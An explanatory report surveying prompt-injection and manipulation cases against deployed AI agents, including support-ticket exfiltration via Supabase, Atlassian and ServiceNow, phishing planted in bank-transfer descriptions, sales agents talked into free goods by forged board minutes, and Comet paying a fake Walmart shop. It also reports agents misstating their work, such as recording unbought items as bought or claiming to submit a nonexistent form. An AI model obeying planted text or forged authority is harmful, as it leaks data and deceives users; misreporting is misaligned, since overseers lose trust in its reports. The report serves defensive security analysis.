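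Criminals stole data from Salesforce's customers in 2025 by deceiving people rather than AI agents. Mitchell describes two cases. At Workday, which sells software for managing staff, attackers contacted employees while posing as colleagues from human resources or IT. At Google, they persuaded administrators to install a fake version of a Salesforce data tool. As long as such methods work, criminals may have little reason to plant text in a form and wait for an agent to read it.

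Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed, because an agent reading customer records looks like normal business. Companies could search their old leads for planted instructions, as Noma recommended, but apparently nobody has published the results of doing so.

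## Instructions hidden in support tickets and payment references

A customer who files a support ticket can usually reopen it to check for replies. This makes tickets more useful to an attacker than the lead forms researchers used against Salesforce, because an agent can write stolen data into the ticket instead of sending it to an outside server. In three demonstrations published in 2025, a ticket reached an assistant working for someone with far more access than the ticket's author. Two demonstrations from 2026 used a similar method in banking, with the text planted in the description of a bank transfer. In those, the person at risk was the assistant's own user.

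### A developer's assistant and a table of tokens

Supabase provides databases for software developers and a connector that lets AI assistants query them. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking models to outside tools and data. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis set up a Supabase database containing support tickets and connected it to Cursor, an AI assistant for programmers.

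*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises the test, in which a developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets. One ticket contained text addressed to the assistant. Cursor then read a private table of integration tokens (credentials that one piece of software uses to log in to another) and posted the contents as a new message in the ticket, where the attacker could read them.

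Pomerium, another security vendor, explains that the customer in this scenario could only create their own tickets and messages. Human support staff could read and answer tickets but had no rights to the sensitive tables, so they could not have given away the tokens even if someone had tricked them. The developer's assistant connected through a special role that could query anything in the database.

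General Analysis wrote that this role bypassed row-level security, the database rules that determine which records each user may see. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass those rules, but acknowledged that the connector had higher privileges in this case. The two companies disagree mostly about wording, since the database enforced its rules correctly and those rules exempted the role the assistant was using.

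Supabase accepted that the scenario was realistic. It said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, and that the problem came from the way language models interact with tools rather than from MCP in particular. It had wrapped query results in warnings to the model, tested those warnings on weaker models and experimented with classifiers. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice now is never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live records of real customers).

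That advice would have prevented this leak, but the people who most need it may not follow it. Supabase observed that many people who build software by prompting an AI work directly on their live database and have no security team to stop them.

Supabase's documentation already recommended a less drastic option, which was to connect the assistant in read-only mode. Willison pointed out that this would have stopped the assistant from writing the data to the ticket, where the attacker could read it. But the assistant could still have read the tokens, and another tool connected to it might have sent them out. Willison considered the risk enormous even in read-only mode.

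### A support engineer's permissions

Companies use Atlassian's Jira Service Management to run help desks. In May 2025, Atlassian launched an MCP server that lets employees use an AI assistant to summarise tickets, draft replies and update records. A month later, three researchers at Cato Networks, a network security company, published an attack on this setup.

Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol*, describe how an outsider submitted a ticket containing hidden instructions. A support engineer later handled the ticket with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, connected through Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The assistant followed the instructions using the engineer's permissions, retrieved internal help-desk data that the outsider had no right to see, and wrote it into the ticket. The outsider never connected to the MCP server.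 The researchers don't state in their written account how much data the assistant retrieved or how often the attack worked.

Willison (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol*, compared the result with Atlassian's promise that the server would keep data secure and within users' permissions. The part about permissions was true, since the assistant apparently read nothing the engineer could not have read. But the engineer was allowed to see internal data because they were trusted not to show it to customers, and the assistant did not keep it from them.

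Waizel and colleagues called the risk a pattern that isn't specific to one vendor. Some later work supports them. According to Snyk (2025), Zenity Labs also found that a Jira ticket could redirect Cursor. Neither Cato's account nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* includes a response from Atlassian.

The researchers also found many companies' Atlassian service portals through a web search and suggested that attackers could target them. Like Zenity's count of Copilot Studio agents, this shows only that attackers could easily find somewhere to submit a ticket.

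### ServiceNow agents that recruited each other

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to manage support requests and other routine work. Its Now Assist agents can pass tasks to one another when one lacks the necessary tools. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security for business software, showed that planted text could exploit these handoffs.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, tested ServiceNow's agents with its prompt injection protection on throughout. He created an account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket containing an injection. An administrator then gave the ticket to a ready-made agent that categorised tickets. This agent recruited a second one, which could read, create and update records, and the second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's. In further tests, Costello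 got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email records out of the system.

Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, so both agents in this test had the administrator's privileges, though they had different tools. The low-privileged party was the person who had written the ticket. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* misleadingly describes the attack as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones.

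The damage therefore depended on who asked the agent to categorise the ticket. If a junior employee had asked, the agent could have accessed only what that employee could. The attacker also needed an account on the system, so the test is better evidence of a danger from insiders, or from someone with a stolen login, than from the general public.

### Flaw or setting

| Demonstration | Whose permissions the assistant used | What it reached | Vendor's position |
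|---|---|---|---|
| General Analysis on Supabase | A developer's, with full access to the database | A private table of tokens | A general risk of connecting models to tools |
| Cato on Atlassian | A support engineer's | Internal help-desk data | No response in the published accounts |
| AppOmni on ServiceNow | An administrator's | A restricted ticket and, in other tests, the administrator role | Intended behaviour |

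ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to make this clearer. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as calling the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default options.

By default, both language models that customers could choose supported cooperation between agents, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and every published agent was visible to its teammates. Customers could change the grouping or require a person to approve sensitive actions. According to AppOmni, the attacks succeed only when the tools run without such approval.

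This is a setting, but that is as weak an excuse for an unsafe default here as it was with Copilot Studio. AppOmni writes that most users, and even platform administrators, are unaware of the components that pass tasks between agents, so clearer documentation is unlikely to help them. ServiceNow could have left cooperation between agents off until customers turned it on.

AppOmni had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. On 19 November 2025, the day it published the research, AppOmni (2025) announced a product that blocks injections against Now Assist. Its factual claims are still credible, because ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour and disputed only whether it was a fault.

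Supabase's response was better for customers, although it too declined to call the problem a flaw in its product. It accepted responsibility for helping inexperienced developers and planned a "production mode" that would restrict riskier behaviour in projects with real customer data.

### A transfer of two cents

bunq is a Dutch online bank with about 20 million users. Its assistant, Finn, answers questions about their spending and handles most of their support requests. In April 2026 the security company Blue41 reported that anyone able to send a customer money could use bunq's assistant to deceive that customer.

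*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker sent a customer €0.02 with an injection in the transfer's description. When the customer later opened the banking app and asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions, the software retrieved them, including the attacker's description, and added them to the model's input. The assistant then presented a phishing message, a request to reauthenticate that appeared to come from the bank. Such a message could mention the customer's real transactions, which would make it more convincing than an ordinary phishing email.

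When the article appeared on the discussion site Hacker News in June, one reader argued that the attack was impractical because the victim would have to receive a strange payment, ask the assistant about it and click the link. Vissers, writing as tvissers (2026), in *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*, agreed that it was "not a one-click account takeover" but replied that the customer did not need to ask about the strange payment. Any question that made the assistant fetch recent transactions could also make it read the planted text.

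According to bunq (2025), the question Finn answers most often is how much the customer spent on groceries that month. It is unclear whether that question would have triggered the attack, because Blue41 doesn't say whether the assistant retrieved incoming payments when someone asked only about purchases.

### Why the filters missed it

bunq already had filters against prompt injection. Blue41's article shows a crude injection that a filter caught with high confidence and a subtler one that was hard to distinguish from an ordinary payment description. The filter judged the description on its own, and on its own the text seemed harmless. It became dangerous only when the model read it together with the customer's question and generated an answer in the bank's name.

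A stricter filter that blocked everything resembling an instruction would have kept many ordinary payments from the assistant, because legitimate payment descriptions, like legitimate support tickets, often contain requests.

Checking the assistant's replies would have been easier. A bank knows which web addresses belong to it, so ordinary software can remove every other link without judging anyone's intentions. The assistant might still have displayed a misleading sentence, but the customer would have had no link to follow.

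### What the assistant could and could not do

The demonstration ended with the phishing message. The assistant did not move any money, and a customer who ignored the message would have lost nothing. To get into the account, the attacker would still have needed the customer to hand over login details, and might also have had to pass further security checks.

Blue41 doesn't list the assistant's tools, and the other public descriptions of Finn are undated, so they are hard to match to the version it tested. In an article produced in partnership with Amazon's cloud business, The Stack quotes bunq's machine learning lead, Benjamin Kleppe, as saying that Finn can "carry out actions in your name" and can access the same data as the customer. Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude* also describes an assistant that acts for users, but presents moving money between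 a customer's accounts as a future capability. Neither suggests that Finn could pay a stranger, and Blue41 does not claim that it could.

Kleppe also describes a design that might make such attacks harder. A smaller agent searches the customer's transactions and gives the main model only a short summary. Planted text would have to be included in that summary to affect the final answer. But bunq introduced the smaller agents to reduce costs and improve its answers. They still read the untrusted descriptions, so an attacker might be able to redirect one of them instead.

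### What is known about the fix

Vissers and Van hamme say they discussed several remedies with bunq, including giving the assistant fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links and monitoring the assistant for unusual replies. Blue41 and the bank then "validated together" that the changes had fixed the vulnerability. The article does not say which remedies bunq adopted or whether anyone tried new injections against them. Willison complained about this omission in the Hacker News discussion.

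The missing details matter because some possible fixes are much stronger than others. Withholding transfer descriptions from the assistant would block the attack however it was worded. But if bunq mainly improved its filter, the joint validation may show only that the original wording no longer works, as with Microsoft's fix for Zenity's email attack.

bunq itself appears to have made no public statement about the vulnerability. The original article also disappeared from Blue41's website by 11 June, the day after the Hacker News discussion began, according to readers there. Blue41 has also published a nearly identical version that refers only to "a leading European bank". It has not publicly explained the change. The technical claims are the same in both versions, so the removal of bunq's name does not amount to a retraction.

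The whole account comes from Blue41, which did the testing and sells monitoring for AI agents. Blue41 is also the only source for bunq's part in validating the fix. The case probably counts as a demonstration on a live product, although Blue41 calls it a "controlled demonstration" and does not say whether the test used the public version of the app.

### A second bank

A separate test makes Blue41's claim more plausible. In August 2026, Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reported a more serious vulnerability in the assistant of the company's own business bank, which it did not name. The bank's website let code in the assistant's replies run in the customer's browser. If a customer asked for the month's transactions, text from payment references could end up in the reply and compromise their logged-in session.

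The researchers retrieved only their own email address. They wrote that multi-factor authentication would have been the only remaining obstacle to emptying an account. In the published test, they repeated some of the planted instructions in their own question to the assistant, because they were using their company's real account and did not want to send too many suspicious payments. The test therefore shows that code could travel from a payment reference into the browser, but leaves some doubt about whether an innocent question would have been enough.

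Positive Security reported the problem on 13 July 2026. The bank at first classified it as something users could do only to themselves, but said on 15 July that it should be fixed. A quick retest suggested that the website now displayed any code in the assistant's replies as harmless text.

This fix is easier to trust than bunq's because Positive Security explains what changed and because the fix doesn't depend on how the model behaves. It is also narrower, since a planted payment reference could presumably still influence what the assistant tells a customer, which was all the attack on bunq required.

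### Acting on data and misleading the user

In the ticket cases, the assistant carried out the attack itself after an employee made a routine request, and the employee did not have to be fooled. The bank assistant only wrote a reply, and the attack would have failed unless the customer believed it.

This difference affects which precautions help. Requiring approval could have stopped the ticket attacks, because an employee who asked for a list of tickets has good reason to refuse when the assistant tries to copy a private table into one of them. Supabase recommends requiring approval but warns that people grow tired of approving every step. Approval would not have helped bunq's customer, because the assistant was not trying to use a tool for the attacker, and the customer it was deceiving would have been the one giving approval. Making the assistant read-only would not have helped either.

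The bank attack is harder in some ways than one sent through a support ticket. The attacker needs the victim's account number and a bank account to pay from, and the transfer leaves a record of the sender, although criminals can use accounts in other people's names. A support ticket is usually free and may require only an email address.

On the other hand, the phishing message would have reached customers inside their bank's app, which people learn to open instead of clicking links in emails. Customers are probably more likely to believe a message there, although nobody seems to have measured how many would.

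The two kinds of attack can also be combined, so that an assistant misuses one employee's permissions and then helps deceive another employee. Waizel and colleagues describe, but did not test, a hypothetical case in which an attacker takes over the email account of a company's business partner and submits a ticket. An employee's assistant then adds a comment with a malicious link to every open issue, and a colleague clicks the link because it appears in the company's own system.

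Banks may move in the same direction as they give their assistants more to do. If an assistant can make payments, text in a transfer description could lead it to attempt one, and the attacker would no longer need to persuade the customer. Anthropic's account of bunq's plans gives the example of a transfer from a customer's main account to their holiday savings. If the payment software allowed only transfers between a customer's own accounts, an injection could move money to the wrong account but not to a stranger.

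## Sellers' agents talked into discounts and free goods

Customers can also get a company's sales agent to act against the company's interests by typing into the chat. The best-known cases are a car dealership's chatbot from 2023, which could only send messages, and several office shops from 2025, whose agents set real prices. The known losses are small, and the shops' operators expected people to try to fool the agents.

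### A Chevrolet for one dollar

In December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealership in California, had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website, supplied by Fullpath, which sells marketing software to car dealers. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), Chris White, a software engineer, was looking at cars on the site and asked the chatbot to write code to see how general it was. The chatbot wrote the code, White's screenshots went viral, and other people came to see what they could get it to do.

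One of them, Chris Bakke, got the chatbot to accept $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV. Futurism reported that the chatbot also said the offer was legally binding. According to The Decoder, Bakke had given it that wording and told it to agree with customers. This was direct injection on a live product by a prankster rather than a researcher.

No sale followed. Business Insider noted that the offer was not legally binding, which seems right, because a buyer who dictated the seller's acceptance would struggle to claim to have relied on it, and $1 for a new SUV is an obvious joke. No report suggests that the chatbot could draw up a contract, take payment or release a car. Employees, who had no reason to honor the offer, would have had to do all that.

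In a less famous conversation, Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The Decoder reports that the chatbot cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added extras, including a weekend at a resort. This might have cost the dealership more than the $1 Tahoe offer, because a salesperson would refuse to sell a Tahoe for $1 but might honour a 7% discount that a customer could show them in writing.

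Fullpath shut down the chatbot on that dealer's site. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told Business Insider that most attempts had failed, although some people had kept trying for hours. He also said the chatbot had never disclosed confidential dealership data. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused. The motoring site Motor1 later tried the same trick on other chatbots and failed, as it reported in *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*.

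### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout, and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, restocked it. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, talked to customers on Slack and could change the prices at the checkout.

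Anthropic's employees persuaded the agent to issue many discount codes and to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned why it offered a 25% staff discount when almost all its customers were staff, the agent said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help with making harmful substances. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant other requests.

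Persuasion explains only part of the loss. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost. The agent had been quoting prices without doing any research, so an honest customer would have got the same deal.

Much of the haggling barely counts as prompt injection, because someone who asks for a discount and gets one has not overridden any instruction unless the operator has forbidden discounts. The main fault was that the agent could set any price, including zero.

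Andon Labs installed similar shops at other technology companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, and concludes that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. One agent started a promotion in which everything cost $1, and a customer talked it into selling $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit.

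Andon Labs describes this as a direct loss of $49,000, which is probably far too high because the agent later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders from the promotion. A snack shop could also hardly have supplied $50,000 worth of goods.

At another shop, people created a Slack profile that looked identical to an Andon Labs employee's and got the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only users' names, so it could not tell the two accounts apart. Nobody received a laptop at that price, because a person at Andon Labs still had to make the final purchase.

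### A supervisor with the same weaknesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports better results in a December follow-up on the project's second phase. The company switched to newer Claude models and gave the agent better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

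After the supervisor arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the supervisor approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item rather than part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite the supervisor, and noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots.

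Procedures helped more. Anthropic told the shopkeeping agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering requests for new products. Customers then paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Money-losing weeks largely disappeared as the second phase went on.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from better resistance to manipulation. Anthropic kept changing several things at once. Its employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals, and fewer attempts would reduce the shop's losses even if its agent were as easy to fool as before.

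The agent remained easy to fool in other ways. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the supervisor. The agent believed this, confused naming the supervisor with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff had become chief executive. The people running the project had to restore the supervisor.

### Forged board papers in a newsroom

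Anthropic wanted new testers and invited journalists at the Wall Street Journal to try both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern's Journal article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the three weeks that followed. The shop opened in mid-November with a balance of $1,000. The first version, based on the older Claude model, was strict while only a handful of people used it, and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

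Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. After one of them, the investigative reporter Katherine Long, exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent, it announced two hours of free goods. A colleague, Rob Barry, cited an invented company rule and told the agent to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away.

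By then the shop had lost more than $1,000. The article's headline gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars", possibly because the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

In this version, Stern had to approve every purchase. She presumably approved the PlayStation, since she was there to see what the agent would do. Andon Labs had stopped the $5 MacBooks with the same kind of check. Human approval protects a company's money only if the approver is trying to protect it, as a shop owner normally would be.

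The second version had a newer model and the supervising agent, and could place individual orders of up to $80 without approval. The supervisor ended the free promotion, and for a while the shopkeeper rejected requests for lower prices. Long then produced the minutes of an imaginary board meeting and a forged document about the business's legal purpose. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the supervisor's authority and all sales for profit.

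The shopkeeping agent told the supervisor that the minutes appeared fabricated. The supervisor replied that Long must get one of several named colleagues to confirm the meeting before anyone acted on the minutes. After the two agents discussed it further, the supervisor accepted the minutes anyway, and everything in the shop was free again.

The forgery worked even though both agents had identified it as a probable fake. The supervisor had also come up with a sensible check, but nothing forced it to wait for the answer. If the checkout software had required one of those colleagues to confirm any general price cut from their own account, the agents could have accepted the forgery without giving away the stock.

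Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals because the conversation had grown so long. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's team for testing such risks, also told Stern that this model had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic provides to Claude's users. A company selling to the public would probably add more safeguards, but it would also have to deal with strangers, whereas the journalists were colleagues whose names everyone knew.

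### A later test at Fortune

In 2026 a newer agent from Andon Labs, Vendo, did better against a forged document. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. One gave it a fake letter on a hotel's letterhead that mentioned senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it, and also refused to buy firearms and marijuana.

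This is encouraging but weak evidence, because rejecting one letter is much easier than withstanding weeks of pressure from a newsroom. Vendo also mishandled honest requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference.

Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, told Fortune that he doubted humans could run the vending machine in Anthropic's office much better than the agent now does. The article gives no sales or loss figures to support this. Petersson acknowledged that agents do worse in more complicated businesses, such as the shop and cafés that Andon Labs has since opened.

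### An unnamed retailer's shopping assistant

In July 2026 Rein Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published an attack with potentially much worse consequences than free snacks. The target was an assistant that helps customers find and compare products in a major retailer's shopping app. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the researchers used only the public app and had no special access.

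The attack began with indirect injection through the assistant's comparison feature, which could retrieve content from outside websites. The retailer had a filter to keep conversations on shopping, but did not apply it consistently to everything a customer could enter. Rein says its researchers obtained some of the assistant's internal instructions and details of its tools, and eventually ran their own code in the system behind it. They also found Google Maps keys in the app's network traffic, a weakness that doesn't depend on the language model.

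Someone who can run code on the system behind an assistant does not need to persuade the assistant of anything. How much they could do depends on what else that system can reach, which the published account does not specify. Rein said it had modified no production systems and had seen no user data beyond its own test session. SecurityInfoWatch does not report that the researchers changed a price, placed an order or obtained a refund.

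Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the test, ask the retailer whether it agrees, or find out whether the code ran in an isolated environment or close to customers' records. Rein reported the problem on 13 March and said the retailer had still not fixed it by 16 July. No public update seems to have followed.

Rein also had a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers set out to show that companies can't protect agents just by inspecting the text that enters and leaves the model, and Rein sells a product that monitors what agents do as they run. *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the company's new funding in October. The conclusion about filters is plausible, given how bunq's filter failed, but an anonymous case adds little evidence for it.

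Bounty payments are further evidence that live agents have serious weaknesses. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that De Ceukelaire's research on such agents earned more than $50,000 in bounties within a few weekends.

### From a bad answer to a loss

Whether an agent can act on what it is persuaded to say matters more than the statement itself. The Chevrolet chatbot made the most absurd promise but only embarrassed the dealership, while the Journal's agent could carry out its own bad decisions.

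| Agent | What it could do | What people got it to do | What stood between the answer and a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet chatbot | Answer questions | Agree to sell a Tahoe for $1 | Employees had to complete any sale |
| Andon Labs shop | Agree prices and request orders | Agree to sell MacBooks for $5 | A person made the final purchase |
| Journal shop, first version | Set prices and request purchases | Give away its stock and a PlayStation | A person approved purchases but let them through |
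| Journal shop, second version | Set prices and place orders of up to $80 | Make everything free again | Nothing, for goods already in stock |
| Unnamed retailer's assistant | Retrieve web pages and use back-end tools | Run outsiders' code, according to Rein | Unknown |

The $80 limit was sensible, but it applied only to the agent's purchases and didn't stop the agent from giving away stock already in the machine. A minimum price in the checkout software would have prevented that, whatever the agent believed about the board. The shop could still have run promotions if a person had set the terms.

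Refunds need a similar limit, as the supervising agent's record suggests. A cap on each refund doesn't stop customers from coming back for more. At the hypothetical lamp retailer, whose agent can refund up to $200 at a time, 50 undeserved refunds of $150 would cost $7,500 without exceeding the cap. A daily limit on total refunds would reduce the loss.

An agent that can only read from a back-end system can also do harm, mainly to other customers. Tenable (2026) found that a Yuma AI chatbot used by several online shops would tell anyone who supplied a customer's email address or an order number what the customer had bought and where it was going. Tenable listed no known solution. As with Meta's recovery tool, the person asking didn't have to trick the model, because the system never checked that the order was theirs.

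## Shopping agents and fake shops

A shopping agent has to decide whether to trust a seller, whereas the sellers' agents lost money by trusting customers. In August 2025 a security company showed that one shopping agent would sometimes give saved card details to a fake Walmart shop, even though the shop contained no prompt injection. Shoppers have since lost money at fake shops that a chatbot recommended, but in the known cases the shoppers made the payments, not an agent.

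### The fake Walmart

Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine. Its built-in agent can click, type and fill in forms for the user. Guardio, which sells consumers protection against online scams, describes three tests of this agent in *Scamlexity*, published on 20 August 2025 according to Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* (2025). Guardio chose Comet because no other publicly available browser could yet carry out whole tasks without supervision.

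For the first test, the researchers used a single prompt to Lovable, an AI website builder, to make a copy of a Walmart shop. The shop took about ten seconds to set up and had realistic product listings and a checkout. They opened it in Comet themselves and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch.

The agent read the page's code, found the watch and added it to the cart. It then filled in the address and card details saved in the browser and completed the order, without asking for confirmation. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* notes that the shop's logo and web address were obviously wrong. Guardio thought the agent ignored such clues because looking for them was not part of its task.

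The agent mistakenly trusted the seller. The page contained no instructions to do anything the user had not requested, so a prompt injection filter would have had nothing to block.

Being on a shop's page is poor evidence that the user has checked the seller, because people often reach fake shops through misleading adverts, spam or manipulated search results, as Guardio points out. The researchers never asked Comet to find a good place to buy a watch, and a user who opens a shop and tells an agent to buy something there has arguably chosen the seller. But the user had asked for a watch from what looked like Walmart, which gave the agent reason to check the address before paying.

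Comet uses Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns browsers about known dangerous sites. Safe Browsing did not flag the shop, but this is weak evidence of a gap in the service, because the shop was new and nobody had yet had a reason to report it. Guardio's second test is better evidence, because it used a real phishing page imitating the bank Wells Fargo that Safe Browsing had still not flagged after several days in use.

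In that test, Guardio sent an email posing as the bank from a new account that clearly did not belong to a bank. Comet listed the message as a task, opened the link and treated the login page as real. Press accounts make the result sound slightly worse than Guardio's own account does. Engadget wrote that Comet entered the username and password, but Guardio wrote that Comet prompted the user to enter them and helped fill in the form.

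Only the third test involved prompt injection. Hidden text in a fake captcha, a check meant to tell people from bots, led Comet to click a button that downloaded a file, which in this case was harmless.

### How often Comet paid

Guardio ran the shop test several times. On some runs Comet refused because it suspected a scam, and on others it stopped and asked the user to complete the checkout. Guardio did not publish the number of runs or how many ended in a purchase, so the attack's success rate is unknown.

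Comet was more cautious when the Australian technology site iTnews tried it for ordinary online shopping. iTnews reports in *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* that the agent filled a cart with the goods the user specified but would not check out with personal and payment details. The article also says Comet was supposed to refuse to enter such details or finalise a transaction, for privacy and security reasons.

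The two results are compatible, since Guardio had also seen Comet hand the checkout back to the user. The sites, the wording of the request or the version of Comet may also have differed. But if Perplexity intended Comet never to enter card details, Guardio's purchases show that this rule worked only some of the time. Perplexity has not explained how it was enforced.

The researchers made the fake shop but used the real browser, so the test counts as a demonstration on a live product. It shows that Comet could give card details to a fake shop in August 2025, but not how likely this was for an ordinary user or whether Comet would have found such a shop by itself.

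### A second test and Perplexity's response

Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering*, a 2026 follow-up, concerns a fake refund rather than a purchase. In the scenario, a user receives an invoice from a pet supply shop for something they don't remember buying, and asks Comet to log in to their account and submit a refund form. Guardio had made a fake login page for the shop.

The first version was deliberately crude, and Comet warned that it looked like phishing. Comet also objected to the second and third versions. On the fourth, it entered the login details and reported submitting a refund form that did not exist. The whole process took less than four minutes.

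Comet's early refusals show that it could recognise a bad fake, but they are not clear evidence that it had improved, since it had also refused the fake Walmart on some runs. The fourth version matters more, because a scammer can test a page privately on the same agent that the victims use and publish it only once it works. To test a page meant for human victims, the scammer has to show it to real people, some of whom will report it.

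In Guardio's first test, Comet treated the same shop differently from one run to the next. This counts against Guardio's claim that a scam that works on one agent will work on everyone who uses that agent. But a page that fooled the agent on only a minority of visits could still be profitable.

Perplexity had not publicly responded to the 2025 findings when CyberInsider reported on them. iTnews asked the company for comment but had not received any by publication. Perplexity does not appear to have publicly replied about the fake Walmart since then.

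Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that Perplexity hired the security firm to attack the browser before its launch, and that four kinds of prompt injection could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. Perplexity responded with a blog post and a research paper on prompt injection. This counts in the company's favour, but the audit's findings concerned prompt injection rather than fake shops.

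Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October that cited press coverage of Guardio's tests, among other reports, as evidence that Comet was vulnerable to scams. The letter does not independently confirm Guardio's findings, because Amazon relied on other people's research for this claim.

### Fake shops in chatbots' answers

Guardio's researchers took Comet to the fake shop. In practice, a chatbot may direct a shopper to a fake shop when asked where to buy something, without an advert or a spam email.

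In June 2026 The Guardian reported that Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, had found cloned shops among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. One imitated Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer. The retailer had gone into administration (a form of insolvency) in January and become part of the clothing chain Next. Futurism reported that ChatGPT recommended fraudulent sites when asked for the brand's popular bags. Anna Jones of Ask Silver said Russell & Bromley no longer had an official website, but customers would probably still search for one.

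Ask Silver also found a clone of Dunelm, which sells home furnishings. According to TechSpot, sites of this kind accept orders, deliver nothing and steal buyers' payment details.

It is unclear how the clones got into ChatGPT's answers. Android Authority reports that researchers suspect "AI poisoning", in which scammers publish material designed to make language models pick up their sites. That would be a deliberate attack on the chatbot, but it need not involve prompt injection, because scammers can make a page look relevant without including any instructions to the model. The Russell & Bromley clone may simply have been the closest match to the question, since the brand no longer has an official site. This wouldn't explain the Dunelm clone, since Dunelm still trades.

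Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, tried to measure how common such answers are. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. The questions covered the best websites for buying a brand's products, alternative sellers, international delivery and regional sites. Over two rounds Podqi collected 6,795 answers, about 9% of which included a risky site, as Antipov reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (2026).

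In *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports that 15% of Perplexity's answers included a risky site, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers across all three services that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky site.

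The overall figure of 9% is higher than the share of answers that would send a shopper to a fake shop, because it includes the warnings and because Podqi's definition of a risky site covers sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses as well as shops that impersonate a brand. Together, the two percentages mean that the chatbots actively recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers.

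Anyone can buy an abandoned web address after it expires, as happened in the ForcedLeak test on Salesforce. A chatbot that recommends a dead address could therefore send shoppers to a scam site later, even if its answer stays the same.

Risky sites appeared in 16% of the answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery. Some of the regional shops the chatbots named had never existed. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy, with goods guaranteed to be authentic. Risky links appeared about half as often for famous brands as for smaller ones.

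Between the two rounds in September, the share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7%. Two rounds in one month are too few to establish a trend, but the drop shows that such figures can quickly go out of date. Podqi also wrote the questions itself, and did not measure how many people clicked on links to risky sites or lost money.

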